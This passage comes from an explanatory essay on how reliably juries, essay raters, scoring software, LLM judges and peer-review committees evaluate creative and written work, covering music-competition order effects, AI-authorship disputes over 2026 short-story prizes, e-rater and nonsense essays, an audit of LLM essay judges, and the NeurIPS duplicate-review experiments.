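| 5–8 | 8 | 6 | 13 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 9–12 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

If the order of performance made no difference, about seven pianists from each evening would have finished in the top four. Only four from the first evening did, compared with eleven from the fifth. Other research found that the second pianist of an evening also had an advantage over the first. The effect of order was much weaker in the violin competition.

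Ginsburgh suggests that the jurors grade less severely as the week goes on. Each finalist plays a concerto written for the competition, which the jurors have never heard before and may come to like as it grows familiar. In *The reliability/validity of cognitive/emotional approaches to the evaluation of musical performance*, Parncutt (2018) adds that jurors may remember recent performances more vividly, or begin with expectations that no one can meet. The rules made the problem worse, because jurors had to enter their grades each evening and, unlike Booker judges, couldn't revise them later.

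Ginsburgh and Weyers go further and say that the finalists seem to be randomly ranked. The counts show that luck affected the ranking, but they don't support this stronger claim, because talent could still have had a larger effect.

The random draw also makes it possible to test whether the ranking affects careers. Pianists who rank higher tend to be more successful later, but talent might explain both. The playing order can't depend on talent, and no concert promoter is likely to care which evening someone played years earlier. If pianists with unlucky slots go on to have worse careers, the probable reason is that the slots lowered their rank. Economists call a variable used in this way an instrument, and the simplest version of the calculation is a ratio:

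effect of one place in the ranking = difference in later success between slots / difference in average rank between slots

Suppose pianists in unlucky slots finish two places lower on average, and critics later rate them three points lower. Each lost place then lowers the critics' rating by 1.5 points.

Ginsburgh measured success partly by asking twelve critics to rate each of the 132 finalists from 0 to 4, for a maximum of 48 points. In a plain comparison, each step up in the ranking was associated with about 1.5 more points. When he used instrumental variables, the estimate rose to about 2.4. The increase is surprising because a plain comparison should exaggerate the effect of rank if better pianists rank higher. The increase fits Ginsburgh's view that the jury probably did not rank the finalists by talent.

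But the second estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.7. Ginsburgh also used gender as an instrument alongside the draw, because women tended to rank lower in the finals. Gender isn't randomly assigned, and it can affect a pianist's career in other ways. If women got fewer engagements or recordings for reasons unrelated to the competition, the estimate would wrongly include that as an effect of their rank. The verdict itself plausibly helps a career, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

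Later success is therefore a poor test of any judge whose verdicts people can see and act on. The same will be true of AI judges if magazines publish the stories those judges score highly. Keeping the scores secret, or publishing some lower-scoring stories chosen at random, would make the test fairer.

### The consensual assessment technique

The consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982, treats expert agreement as the measure of creativity and avoids many of the problems of a prize jury. People with experience in a field rate a set of works independently and without set criteria. They judge the works against one another, so a high score means only that a work is good compared with the others in the set.

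Studies that use the technique commonly report reliabilities of about 0.7 to 0.9. These are usually values of Cronbach's alpha, so they measure the reliability of the panel's average rating. Ten judges reach an alpha of 0.85 even if each pair of judges correlates at only 0.36.

Even a panel that scores dependably may give different scores from another kind of panel, so it matters who counts as an expert. In 2008, the psychologist James Kaufman and colleagues had 10 experts and 106 non-experts rate 205 poems, and the two groups' ratings were quite different. But experts are expensive, and researchers disagree about how much experience is enough. For *Art or Artifice?* (2023), a study of short stories, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues recruited lecturers and professors of creative writing, literary agents, and writers with a master's degree in fiction or poetry. The youngest was 24. They admit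 that it is hard to define an expert or an amateur in a field with no clear professional boundaries.

One argument for using experts relies on research in which paid online workers, unlike English teachers, struggled to tell machine-written text from human writing. But identifying machine-written text is a different skill from recognising a good story.

Chakrabarty and colleagues wanted more specific verdicts than a single creativity score, so they worked with eight writers to devise the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, a set of 14 yes-or-no questions about qualities such as pacing, character development and originality of form. Ten other experts then applied the test to 48 stories, with three experts reading each one. Twelve came from *The New Yorker*. Three language models of the time, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, wrote the other 36 from one-sentence summaries of the same plots. The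 experts did not know who had written each story.

Agreement on single questions was modest. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, averaged 0.41:

| Question | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Understandability and coherence | 0.27 |
| Scene versus exposition | 0.27 |
| Character development | 0.31 |
| Originality in thought | 0.40 |
| Narrative ending | 0.48 |
| Originality in theme and content | 0.66 |
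| Rhetorical complexity | 0.66 |

These kappas are much lower than an alpha of 0.85 partly because they describe individual experts rather than a panel's average. Yes-or-no answers also discard information. Two experts who would rate a story's pacing 5 and 6 out of 10 nearly agree, but if one says yes and the other no, their answers count as a complete disagreement.

Counting how many of the 14 tests each story passed removes some of this noise. The experts' totals correlated at 0.69, well above the 0.36 in the ten-judge panel example. By this measure, the writers in the Torrance study agreed more than members of a typical creativity panel might.

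The choice of stories probably explains much of that high figure. The *New Yorker* stories passed an average of 11.9 tests, compared with 1.2 for GPT-3.5 and about 4 for the other two models. If two experts agreed only on these four averages, and their scores for individual stories varied randomly around them with a standard deviation of 2.7 tests, their totals would still correlate at 0.69. The study shows that experts could separate published fiction from the AI fiction of 2023. It provides much less evidence about whether they would agree on the best of twelve *New Yorker* stories, which is closer to a prize jury's task.

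Parncutt argues that asking music jurors to score separate aspects of a performance makes their judgments more consistent but less valid, because no list of aspects can anticipate an exceptional player. He prefers to let jurors judge the performance as a whole. His worry about rubrics is reasonable, but the trade-off isn't inevitable, because adding more independent jurors makes the average score more reliable without restricting what any of them can value.

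### The accusations of 2026

In 2026, readers accused two prize-winning authors of using AI to write their stories, and the organisers cleared both. The first was Jamir Nazir of Trinidad, whose "The Serpent in the Grove" was the Caribbean regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (Farook, 2026) reports that the prize received more than 7,800 entries and that at least seven people had read each winning story. The judges had praised Nazir's language as "precise yet richly evocative", according to The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize*.

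The claim that AI wrote the story rested on its style and on detection software. *AI is writing prize winning fiction*, published by Pangram, which sells an AI detector, reports that a reader pointed to repeated sentence patterns, such as "Not X, not Y, but Z", within days of the announcement. Another user then ran the story through Pangram's detector, which labelled it 100% AI-generated. Pangram then tested all regional winners since 2012 and flagged three of the five from 2026 and one from 2025.

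The magazine *Granta* published the winning stories but had no part in choosing them. Its publisher, Rausing (2026), reported that staff had asked Claude about Nazir's story. Claude answered that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", but picked out some passages that didn't fit. Rausing acknowledged that this analysis might be biased and that the truth might never be known.

In a month-long review, staff at the Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, interviewed the regional winners and examined drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. They did not use AI detectors, saying that doing so raised concerns about consent and that detectors alone can't provide conclusive evidence. Farook, the foundation's director-general, said it was satisfied that no one had used AI to write the winning stories. The judges then named Nazir the overall winner, and their chair, Louise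 Doughty, called the story original and "deeply moving", according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026).

The second case came in October, when *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram had labelled nearly all of "The Blue Fighter" as AI-generated. Its author, Simbarashe Kundizeza of Zimbabwe, had just won the Caine Prize for African Writing. Kundizeza denied this and said the story drew on his family's life. Mutsaka (2026) reported in *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* that he also rejected the suggestion that the story's difference from his earlier work was suspicious, saying that writers change and improve over five years. The Caine Prize trustees had an independent forensic investigator analyse the metadata of four drafts, which recorded up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The trustees found no evidence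 of generative AI and upheld the award in November.

A detector estimates who or what wrote a text, and drafts help to establish who did, but neither shows whether the story is good. The accusations nevertheless changed how people talked about the writing. The judges had called the language of Nazir's story precise. In *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, Dancey-Downs cites a line from it as confusing: "She had the kind of walking that made benches become men".

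The jury may have missed obvious faults. Kejera, who was once shortlisted for the same prize, notes in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (2026) that first readers must get through hundreds of stories quickly, which favours stories that show early what they are about. But readers who have just heard that a machine wrote a story will look for signs of a machine, and may take a strange metaphor for a malfunction. A reader who changed their opinion of the same text was wrong at least once, but the change doesn't show which judgment was wrong.

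Public reaction is also a biased sample, because people who still liked the story had less reason to post about it. The judges' continued support is weak evidence too, since they had reputations to protect. Some readers value a story partly as a particular person's account of a life. If they come to believe no such person wrote it, they can think less of it without having misjudged the prose.

A better way to test the first verdict would be to give the story to new readers, mixed in with other entries, and tell only a random half of the readers about the accusation. The difference between the two groups' ratings would measure the effect of the accusation. The ratings from readers who hadn't heard of it would show how the story compares with the other entries.

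## Essay scoring by trained raters, software and language models

Essay examinations have left better records than prize juries, because testing organisations often have several people score the same work independently. For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) had 53 readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-step scale, without telling them what to look for. The readers included English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31.

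Random error and preferences peculiar to individual readers together accounted for more than half of the variation in grades. The systematic differences between readers mostly followed five "schools of thought" about grading. But the readers also shared some idea of merit. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average grade from all 53 readers would have a reliability of about 0.96, but that figure does not apply to a paper graded by only one reader.

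### Making readers agree

Testing organisations reduce this scatter by training their raters, who learn a rubric and study sample essays. Two raters usually score each essay. Under the standard procedure, the organisation adds the two scores if they match or differ by one point, and a supervisor rereads the essay if they differ by more. Education Week (1995) reported an estimate that two judges' scores typically correlate at about 0.50 or 0.60. If the correlation is 0.55, the sum of two scores has a reliability of 0.71. Agreement was higher on four sets of American school essays that researchers still use, where the two trained raters' scores correlated at 0.62 to 0.77. Those raters read different essays from the 53 readers of 1961, so training may not explain all of the difference between the two groups.

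Critics object that trained raters agree more because they exercise less judgment. Gardiner (2004), in *The Impact of Essay Features on Initial Impressions and Final Assessments*, describes one version of this objection, that raters who give a single overall score read hastily and rely on first impressions. A rubric can also leave out some qualities of an essay. In *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (2024), Les Perelman, a critic of automated scoring at MIT, discusses an extreme case in which students read about plans to dock airships at the Empire State Building and then described the obstacles. The scoring notes listed eight, including flammable gases and violent air currents. Two raters with that list should easily give the same scores, even if they would have disagreed about which answer was better written.

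That was a reading test, so ignoring the prose made sense. Narrowing the criteria is defensible on a writing test too, because a student's grade shouldn't depend on which school of thought the reader belongs to. The drawback, as with a rubric for poems, is that essays get no credit for merits the rubric's writers didn't foresee.

### The first scoring program

In December 1964, Ellis Page and colleagues at the University of Connecticut began developing the first essay-scoring program. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, Page calls the qualities readers care about, such as apt word choice, "trins". The computer couldn't measure trins, so it measured "proxes", features that tend to accompany them, such as the proportion of uncommon words. At least four teachers judged each of 272 school essays, and clerks typed them onto punch cards. The program measured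 30 proxes in each essay, and a regression found the weights that best predicted the teachers' judgments.

The most useful proxes were crude. Average word length correlated with the teachers' judgments at 0.51, the number of commas at 0.34 and essay length at 0.32. All 30 proxes together reached 0.71. Page then used weights from half of a collection of essays to grade the other half, and printed the correlations among four human judges and the program under the heading "Which One is the Computer?" All ten correlations lay between 0.44 and 0.61, and the program's correlations with the judges did not stand out from the judges' correlations with one another.

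Page expected critics to say that a computer could grade mechanics but not creativity. In 1966, 32 English teachers rated 256 essays on five traits, with eight teachers reading each essay. Their pooled ratings had a reliability of 0.85 for mechanics and 0.72 for creativity. By the Spearman–Brown formula, this implies that two individual teachers' ratings would correlate at about 0.41 on mechanics and 0.24 on creativity. Page estimated that the program's predictions would correlate at 0.78 with perfectly reliable ratings of creativity and at 0.69 with perfectly reliable ratings of mechanics. He concluded that the apparent difficulty with creativity came from the human judges.

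Another explanation is that teachers who liked an essay overall also rated it as creative, which psychologists call a halo effect. A program that predicted the overall impression would also predict the creativity ratings, without detecting originality.

Page acknowledged that his programs largely ignored the order of words and sentences, so shuffling an essay's sentences would have had little effect on its grade. The program was as good as a teacher by the standard of inter-rater reliability, but it would have failed one of the simplest tests of responsiveness.

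### The 2012 competition and quadratic weighted kappa

Page's students wrote by hand, and their essays had to be typed up, which computers in schools later made unnecessary. In 2012, the Hewlett Foundation ran the Automated Student Assessment Prize, or ASAP, to test how well software could reproduce human scores. Quillen (2012), in *Hewlett Automated-Essay-Grader Winners Announced*, reports that an open contest split $100,000 among three teams, whose members had backgrounds including particle physics and data analysis. In a separate trial, nine testing companies tried their programs on eight sets of student writing from six states. Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner analysed the trial and concluded that the programs could produce scores similar to human ones.

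Researchers usually measure such similarity with a correlation or with quadratic weighted kappa:

quadratic weighted kappa = 1 − Σ (i − j)² × O(i, j) / Σ (i − j)² × E(i, j)

Here O(i, j) is the share of essays that get score i from one rater and j from the other, and E(i, j) is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each score. The top sum is the average squared gap between the two raters' scores on the same essay, and the bottom sum is the average squared gap when every score from one rater is paired with every score from the other.

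Suppose a teacher and two programs score five essays:

| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 | Essay 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Program A | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Program B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Program A is one point off on two of the five essays, so its average squared gap is 2/5, or 0.4. Pairing every teacher score with every program score gives the average squared gap expected by chance, 2.8, so kappa is 1 − 0.4/2.8, or 0.86. Program B always scores one point lower than Program A. Its average squared gap is 1.4 and its chance value is 3.8, so its kappa is only 0.63. Both programs correlate with the teacher at 0.95. Severity affects kappa but not correlation, though a low kappa doesn't show whether a program was too harsh or put the essays in the wrong order.

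Perelman's main objection to the ASAP trial is that Shermis and Hamner compared the human raters with each other but compared the programs with a final "resolved" score. On four of the eight sets, the resolved score was the higher of the two human scores. On one of these sets, the raters' averages were 1.79 and 1.73, while the resolved scores averaged 1.90. A program trained on resolved scores can learn to give higher scores to match them, but a human rater has no reason to do so.

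Adding the two human scores together also favours the programs, because the sum contains less noise than either score alone. If two raters correlate at 0.70, an equally reliable program would correlate at about 0.76 with the sum of their scores. Perelman found that human raters beat the programs on exact agreement and plain kappa in the sets that did not use the higher score, but results for quadratic weighted kappa and correlation were mixed. The trial showed that the programs came close to human raters, but it was a poor test of whether the programs matched them.

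### Nonsense with top marks

In 2014, Perelman and three students built a program to show how easily scoring software could go wrong. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes the program, which takes up to three keywords and produces pages of nonsense full of long, rare words. One essay included the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Perelman submitted 38 such essays to a practice website for the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants. The site's scoring program, e-rater, made by Educational Testing Service (ETS), gave 16 of them the top score of 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long.

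Like Page's program, e-rater adds up weighted measurements of a text. It scored vocabulary partly by the length and rarity of words, and organisation and development by the number and length of an essay's parts. The nonsense essays rated high on everything it measured.

ETS researchers then repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) generated 106,239 nonsense essays, and e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. They trained a detector that separated nonsense from genuine essays without error on 41,260 test cases. When they ran it on 434,656 essays from real exams, it flagged 90, and human raters had given 89 of those a 1 or marked them as unscorable. (The paper's abstract gives the total flagged as 76, which is the count for one of the five exam tasks.) They also note that on the GRE, a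 large gap between e-rater and a human rater sends the essay to another human, so a nonsense essay would be unlikely to keep a score of 6.

Perelman replied that the detector solves a problem that doesn't exist, since no student can take the generator into an exam. But students can memorise rare words and pad their essays. The evidence on these milder tricks is mixed. When other ETS researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with rarer synonyms, 80 to 90% of the essays kept the same score. But on one GRE task, e-rater scored test takers from mainland China more than half a point higher than human raters did, and ETS researchers suggested that memorised passages might be one reason. A National Education Policy Center commentary rejects the defence that nonsense essays are "bad faith writing", arguing that students can't communicate in good faith with software that understands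 nothing.

E-rater did nevertheless agree with human raters on ordinary essays. Students who write well under time pressure tend to write more and to know more words, so a program can predict their scores from length and vocabulary. An agreement statistic calculated on such essays can't show how the program would score a long essay with a wide vocabulary that makes no sense. The nonsense essays tested this, and interpreting the results required only the common opinion that nonsense doesn't deserve a 6.

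The detector blocks one trick but doesn't change what the other scores are based on. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite a study of Criterion, a classroom system based on e-rater, in which content accounted for only 1 to 6% of the variation in scores. Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *AI-generated Essays*, reported that e-rater also has limitations with language models' essays, which are fluent and make sense.

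### Language models as raters

Language models can respond to an essay's meaning, so they avoid the older programs' most obvious weakness. *LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit from August 2026, tested language models for faults that researchers have long studied in human raters. Its author registered the hypotheses and methods before collecting data, which makes it harder to present a chance result as a prediction.

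The audit used 2,377 essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which scores five skills from 0 to 200 each for a total out of 1,000. The other 1,400 came from four ASAP sets and had scores from two trained raters. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored the ENEM essays at least three times each at temperature 0.7, and eleven of them did the same for the ASAP essays. The whole study took 110,571 model calls and cost about $460.

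The judges differed enormously in severity. These are five of the twelve, with their results on the ENEM essays:

| AI judge | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human score | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

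Llama 3.3 and Sonnet 4.6 were 219 points apart on average, although their scores correlated almost equally with the human scores. All twelve correlations fell between 0.47 and 0.56, so they would not have revealed this difference to someone choosing a judge. The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, with one set of scores per essay and no information about the raters. This leaves each judge's absolute harshness uncertain but doesn't affect the 219-point gap.

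On each set of ASAP essays, the two trained raters' average scores differed by 1% of the scale or less, while the averages of the harshest and most lenient AI judges differed by 15 to 33%. A range across eleven judges is naturally wider than a gap between two people, but the standard deviation of severity was also about 8 to 15 times as large among the AI judges as among the raters.

Severity also depended on the prompt. Rewording the Portuguese rubric left the order of the judges from harshest to most lenient nearly the same, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89. Rewording the English rubric gave a tau of only 0.56, which means about 22% of pairs of judges swapped order.

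A judge's severity can also vary with the quality of the essay. On ENEM, the AI judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 below it for the strongest fifth. Part of this pattern is a statistical artefact, because an essay with a very high human score has probably had a generous rater, and a second rater's score will tend to be lower. The audit avoided this problem on the ASAP essays by sorting them by one rater's scores and comparing the judges' scores with the other's. The judges still understated the differences between weak and strong essays on two of the four sets, but not on the third, and they exaggerated them on the fourth, a set of long narratives.

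The first null result was for the audit's prediction that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with people, as measured by quadratic weighted kappa. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest swap involved a difference of 0.029, and chance alone could produce differences of up to 0.107. The test would have missed any effect smaller than about 0.11, so it rules out only large reversals.

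### New versions and repeated runs

Human raters drift as they tire or change their minds. An AI judge can change overnight when its provider replaces the model. The audit compared five pairs of older and newer models on the ENEM essays, and all five changes shifted the average score by more than chance could explain:

| Change | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
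| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much harsher with the next. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its students' average would fall by 133 points, about three-quarters of a standard deviation, even if they wrote equally well in both years. Amazon's platform hosted all the models, so it is unclear from the audit whether the models themselves or the software that runs them caused the shifts. The platform also cut off access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study, so only eleven judges scored the English essays.

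The second null result was the audit's failed prediction that these updates would cause "silent drift", in which severity changes while agreement with people stays the same. In four of the five cases, agreement clearly changed too. This is mildly good news, because someone who monitors only agreement has some chance of noticing an update.

Repeating a judgment did little to improve its reliability. Nine of the twelve judges reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two. In a generalizability analysis, differences in severity between judges accounted for 16.7% of the variation in ENEM scores, compared with 7.8% for differences between runs. Much of the variation between runs came from the temperature setting, but severity hardly depended on it. No judge's average score changed by more than 9 points between temperatures 0 and 0.7.

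To measure accuracy, the audit used the root-mean-square error, a typical gap between scores that gives extra weight to large gaps. It compared each judge's error with the error between the two trained raters:

| ASAP essay set | Gap between trained raters | Error of the best AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Set 2 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Set 7 | 1.88 | 3.54 |
| Set 8 | 2.74 | 2.63 |

The sets use different scales, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The best AI judge beat the second trained rater on one of the four sets, and even this comparison favors the AI judges because it selects the best of eleven after the results are known. The AI judges did better at ranking essays. Their best correlations with the first rater ranged from 0.51 to 0.69, compared with 0.62 to 0.77 for the second rater.

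### A halo result that reversed

Page's creativity ratings raised the possibility that a general impression of an essay was influencing its separate scores. The audit looked for this halo effect in AI judges. It used a statistical model to remove the effects of each essay's overall level, each judge's severity and each skill's difficulty, then checked whether the remaining differences in scores still rose and fell together across skills. A judge with a strong halo effect gives an essay unexpectedly high marks for both grammar and argument.

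The planned analysis compared AI judges on ENEM with human raters on two ASAP sets. The leftovers correlated at 0.26 on average for the AI judges and 0.15 for the human raters, a difference that barely passed the audit's threshold. But the two groups scored different essays with different rubrics. When the AI judges scored the same ASAP essays on the same traits as the human raters, the result reversed. On one set the AI judges' median was 0.19, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59.

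The human values also rose sharply in the second analysis, although the raters' scores were the same, because the statistical model now included the AI judges. The measure depends too heavily on which judges are included to show whether people or AI judges have the stronger halo effect, and the audit leaves that question open.

### Repairing the scores

The audit also tested remedies, in analyses its author added after registering the plan. The simplest is to have people score some "anchor" essays, calculate the judge's average error on them, and correct its other scores by that amount. Without correction, the typical error on ENEM was 191 points. Ten anchor essays reduced it to 167, thirty to 162 and a hundred to 160. Adjusting the spread of the scores as well reduced it to 154. Most of the benefit came from the first few dozen essays. Most of the error remained, because a fixed correction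 cannot resolve disagreements between the judge and human raters about which essays are better.

Calibration brought Nova Lite's pass/fail decisions closer to those based on human scores. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed by the human score but failed under Nova Lite. After calibration with a hundred anchors, that share fell to 10%, but another 16% now passed under Nova Lite despite failing by the human score. If the human scores are right, the judge still made the wrong decision on about a quarter of the essays.

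Rescoring a fixed set of essays after each update can detect a change of version. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, while the smallest shift, 19 points, required about a hundred. Asking about each skill in a separate prompt reduced the halo effect in the cheaper models, lowering the correlation between the residuals from 0.31 to 0.16.

All twelve judges are now older models, and the audit limited their answers to 100 tokens, which left little room to reason before giving a score. Newer judges allowed longer answers might do better. It is still worth calibrating any judge before using it for pass-or-fail decisions, because the check takes few resources.

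### From essays to art

The trained raters in these studies agree partly because of their training. The audit's AI judges worked from a rubric in a prompt, so in one respect they are more like the untrained readers in the 1961 study than the trained pairs who scored the ASAP essays. Anchor essays give an AI judge some of what training gives a person, by showing it what a particular examination board considers a 6.

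Fiction and art have no such board. An editor could fill that role by scoring a hundred stories and training people, or calibrating AI judges, to match the scores. Agreement would probably rise, but the judges would have learned that editor's standards, and Diederich and colleagues found five schools of thought about student papers alone. High agreement among trained essay raters therefore doesn't show that people could agree as well about stories without training. Page's teachers also agreed least about creativity, which matters more in a story than in an exam essay. *iRULER* cites earlier research, which found that evaluators tend to revise their criteria as they read more work, so the editor's standard may also change.

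Changes in the judge's severity also matter when a benchmark compares this year's stories with last year's and the judge has been updated in between. Rescoring a fixed set of stories would reveal such a change without any human scores, but it couldn't show which version of the judge was more accurate.

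## Peer review: duplicate committees and AI reviewers

Measuring how much a panel's decision depends on its members requires giving the same works to a second panel. Literary prizes don't do this because it doubles the judging. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has done it twice with a sample of submitted papers.

In peer review, other researchers read a paper and advise on whether to publish it. At NeurIPS, each paper usually has three or four reviewers, who score it from 1 to 10. An area chair, a more senior researcher, leads their discussion and recommends accepting or rejecting the paper.

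### Two committees for each paper

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, look back at the first experiment, which they ran as programme chairs in 2014. They picked about 170 of 1,678 submissions at random and split the reviewers into two committees, which each reviewed all of these papers independently. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe a repeat in 2021 with a tenth of 9,122 submissions. In 2014 the area chairs knew which papers had two committees, but in 2021 nobody on the committees did.

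| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Average acceptance rate | 26% | 23% |
| Decisions that differed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Difference expected from random decisions | 39% | 35% |

The last row gives the values expected if each committee accepted papers at random at the average rate. In 2021 that rate was 0.227, so the two committees would disagree on a paper with probability 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 0.35.

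Researchers were alarmed by how often one committee accepted a paper that the other did not. This share uses the same counts as before but divides by the number of acceptances. In 2021 the two committees accepted 206 and 195 papers, a total of 401 acceptances. In 203 of those cases, or 50.6%, the other committee did not accept the paper. Random decisions would have made that 77%. In 2014 the share was 43 out of 87, or 49.4%, compared with 74% for random decisions. If NeurIPS had repeated its review process with new committees, about half of the accepted papers would have been different.

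In 2021, a paper rejected by one committee had only a 15% chance of acceptance by the other. Rejections were more consistent than acceptances mostly because the acceptance rate was low, so the asymmetry is little evidence that reviewers recognise bad papers more reliably than good ones. Random committees would have accepted 23% of the papers that the other rejected. The real committees reversed each other's acceptances and rejections about 35% less often than chance, which is equivalent to a Cohen's kappa of 0.35. For 2014, kappa is 0.33. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports a similar asymmetry for grant applications, where pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81 to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35% of the best. The share of applications that reviewers would fund may also explain part of that gap.

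The 2021 disagreement rate of 23% is probably a little low, because it counts as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, before either committee had decided on them. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764, or 26.6%. Both committees would surely have rejected many of the withdrawn papers, so the rate if every paper had received two decisions should lie between the two figures. Some authors replied only to the committee that had given them higher scores, which could have made the committees disagree more, but this affected only 50 papers, of which two were accepted.

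### Close calls and missed errors

Many of the disagreements were close calls. Area chairs could mark an acceptance or rejection as one that could go the other way. If such a reluctant acceptance counts as agreeing with a rejection, and such a reluctant rejection counts as agreeing with a poster acceptance, the 2021 disagreement rate falls to 16%.

After NeurIPS announced its decisions, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the chairs the other committee's reviews and received comments on 99 of the 203 disputed papers. In 48% of the responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by the original decision, and in only 7%, the chair thought the other committee was right. When papers were not borderline, some committees disagreed about how much a contribution mattered. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect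 proof, that the other had missed.

These disagreements don't all show that someone made a mistake. If every paper had one right decision, a disagreement rate of 23% would mean that at least 11.5% of the decisions were wrong. A committee that accepted a false proof made a mistake. But two committees can disagree about a borderline paper without either being wrong, and on Kölbel's view the same is true when they disagree about how interesting a result is. The experiment didn't count how many disagreements were of each kind, so it can't show how many decisions were wrong.

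The committees agreed much less on which papers were the best. NeurIPS selects a few accepted papers for talks or other special attention, the part of the process that most resembles a literary prize. One committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers and the other chose 25, with only three in common. On average, 89% of one committee's choices were missing from the other's, only slightly below the 97% expected if they had chosen at random.

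### How well single reviewers agree

Most journals can't run duplicate committees, but they can measure how well each paper's reviewers agree. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies of this agreement, covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average intraclass correlation was 0.34 and the average kappa was 0.17, about half the kappa between NeurIPS committees. Neither the discipline nor hiding the authors' names made a significant difference. Larger studies tended to find less agreement, which suggests that small studies that found low agreement often went unpublished, so even 0.34 may be too high.

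Some researchers attribute low measured agreement between reviewers to the choice of statistic. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* argues for alternatives to Cohen's kappa and concludes that reviewers at one German journal agreed substantially about acceptance, but not about rejection. However, the choice of kappa can't explain the low intraclass correlation.

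In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. Given a pair of papers from the same conference, two sets of reviewers preferred the same paper 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If scores follow a normal distribution, this corresponds to a correlation of 0.34 between reviewers, the same as in the meta-analysis. However, the two papers in a pair usually had different reviewers, so a harsh reviewer could make the better paper lose. Two people who each read both papers would probably agree more often.

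Cortes and Lawrence split the variance in the 2014 scores into three parts: 1.28 from reviewers' shared opinions of the papers, 0.24 from differences in reviewers' severity, and 1.27 from individual reviewers' opinions of particular papers. With severity removed, about half of the variance was specific to individual reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence call that half subjective, but it mixes stable opinion with noise, because no reviewer scored the same paper twice. They call the shared part objective quality, though it would also include any prejudice the reviewers shared.

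An even split implies that two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.50. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average scores of two groups of three reviewers should correlate at 0.75. In the experiment, the two committees' average scores correlated at only 0.55, which corresponds to about 0.29 for single reviewers. Much of the gap probably arises because reviewers of the same paper read each other's comments and often adjust their scores, so they agree with each other more than they would with an outside reviewer.

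Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimated how often duplicate committees would disagree at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. Huang had only the ordinary reviews of 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025, so he simulated the second committee. In the simulations, disagreement was 20 to 25%, with no clear trend over time. But when he tested the method against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, with four reviewers per committee, it predicted 21.9% instead of the actual 26.6%. Agreement among reviewers who have discussed a paper therefore seems to overstate how much a new panel would agree with them.

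### Disagreement as information

Editors often want reviewers to disagree. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* gives the example of a paper that uses interviews to study how doctors talk to patients. An editor might send it to one expert on interview methods and another on medical communication. If the first finds the method weak and the second finds the results useful, both can be right, and the editor learns more than from two reviewers who noticed the same thing. Bornmann and colleagues quote John Bailar, who considered too much agreement a sign that editors had chosen redundant reviewers, and Liv Langfeldt, who argued that a panel with low agreement may be highly competent because it represents many views of good research.

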